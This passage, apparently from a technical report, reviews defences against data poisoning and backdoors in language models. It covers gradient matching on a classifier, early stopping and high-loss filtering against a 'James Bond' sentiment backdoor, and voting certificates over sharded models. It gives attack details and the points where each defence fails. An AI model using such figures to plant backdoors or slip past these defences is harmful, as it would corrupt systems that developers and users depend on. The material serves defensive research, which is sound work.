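A developer may only have access to a finished model. For this case, Ru and colleagues propose local gradient matching, the fine-tuning remedy mentioned earlier. As in the team's classification tests, the developer freezes the language model and trains only a small classifier on its features, t. The steps are:

1. Make a second copy of the features by adding a little Gaussian noise δ, so that t′ = t + 0.01δ.
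2. Compute the average gradient of the classifier's loss on each copy.
3. Add the distance between the two gradients to the ordinary loss, with a weight of 0.15.

The classifier then learns to depend less on small disturbances in the features, which the team hopes include those caused by noisy pretraining. Across the team's GPT-2 models, the change in average accuracy over four classification tasks ranged from −0.15 to +0.89 percentage points. The model trained on clean text gained about 0.7 points, more than most of the noisy ones. The method therefore seems to improve classifiers in general, with little evidence that it repairs damage from noise.

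The method helped more with larger models, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, to which the team had added no noise. Average gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.2 points. The method needs little extra computation because it trains only the classifier. For the same reason, it can't change the text a model generates or restore facts the model never learned.

### Stopping early and removing high-loss examples

Developers can also limit how thoroughly a model learns its training data. Wan, Wallace and colleagues tested this on a backdoor in a three-billion-parameter model in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They added 100 mislabelled examples to a fine-tuning set of about 5,000, so that the model would classify negative texts as positive if they mentioned James Bond. After ten passes through this set, the attack worked on 92.8% of test examples.

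| Defence | Attack success | Fall in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | – |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Cut the learning rate to a tenth | 29.9% | 8.0% |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |

Stopping early worked because the model learned the ordinary task faster than the backdoor. In a pretraining run that uses each text once, stopping early mainly means training on less data. It is also unlikely to help when the false answer is more common than the true one, since nothing would then lead the model to learn the true answer first.

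Removing high-loss examples caught half of the poison, but about five in six of the removed examples were clean. The result also depended on when the team measured the loss, which was after two passes over the training data. After six passes, the model had learned the poison so well that catching half of it would have meant removing 53.2% of the data, which is no better than choosing at random. A developer who doesn't know about the attack can't easily tell when to measure.

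### Guarantees from voting

All these defences reduce damage without a guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, offer certificates, proofs that changing up to k training examples can't alter a particular output. Their method divides the training examples into separate groups, called shards, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every token.

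Changing one example can affect only one model, and at worst it moves that model's vote from the winning token to the runner-up. This reduces the winner's lead by two. The winner is therefore safe against k changed examples if

votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

This certifies stability, meaning that the token can't change at all. But many changes are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify validity, meaning that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful token. Suppose 20 models cast 13 votes for one token, five for another and two for others, with none for the harmful token. The winner leads by eight, so it is stable against three changed examples. An attacker would have to move seven votes to make the harmful token win, so the output remains valid against six changed examples.

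In their largest test, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model to choose software tools, dividing 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to produce a different valid tool call, which is almost the most that 500 votes can guarantee. This guarantee doesn't mean that the answer is right. The ensemble chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

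Running all 500 models on one graphics card took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples. Running the models in parallel would restore the original speed at a much higher hardware cost.

Guarantees were much weaker for longer text. With 20 models trained on human preferences between answers, basic voting could guarantee that about six tokens on average would stay unchanged if one training example was altered, and half a token or less if nine were. Practical attacks were less successful than these worst cases allow. Poisoning 10% of the preference data produced attack success rates as high as 48.9% in a single model, but at most 5.7% with voting.

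The certificates cover only the examples used for fine-tuning or preference training, so they don't protect against poison already in the base model. Extending them to pretraining would be very expensive. To guarantee an output against the 250 gibberish documents in the earlier backdoor study, a developer would need at least 501 models to agree, each pretrained separately on a small fraction of the text. The certificates also can't protect against widespread noise. Corrupting 10% of the 50,000 tool-use examples would change 5,000 of them, about 20 times the number that the median certificate covers.
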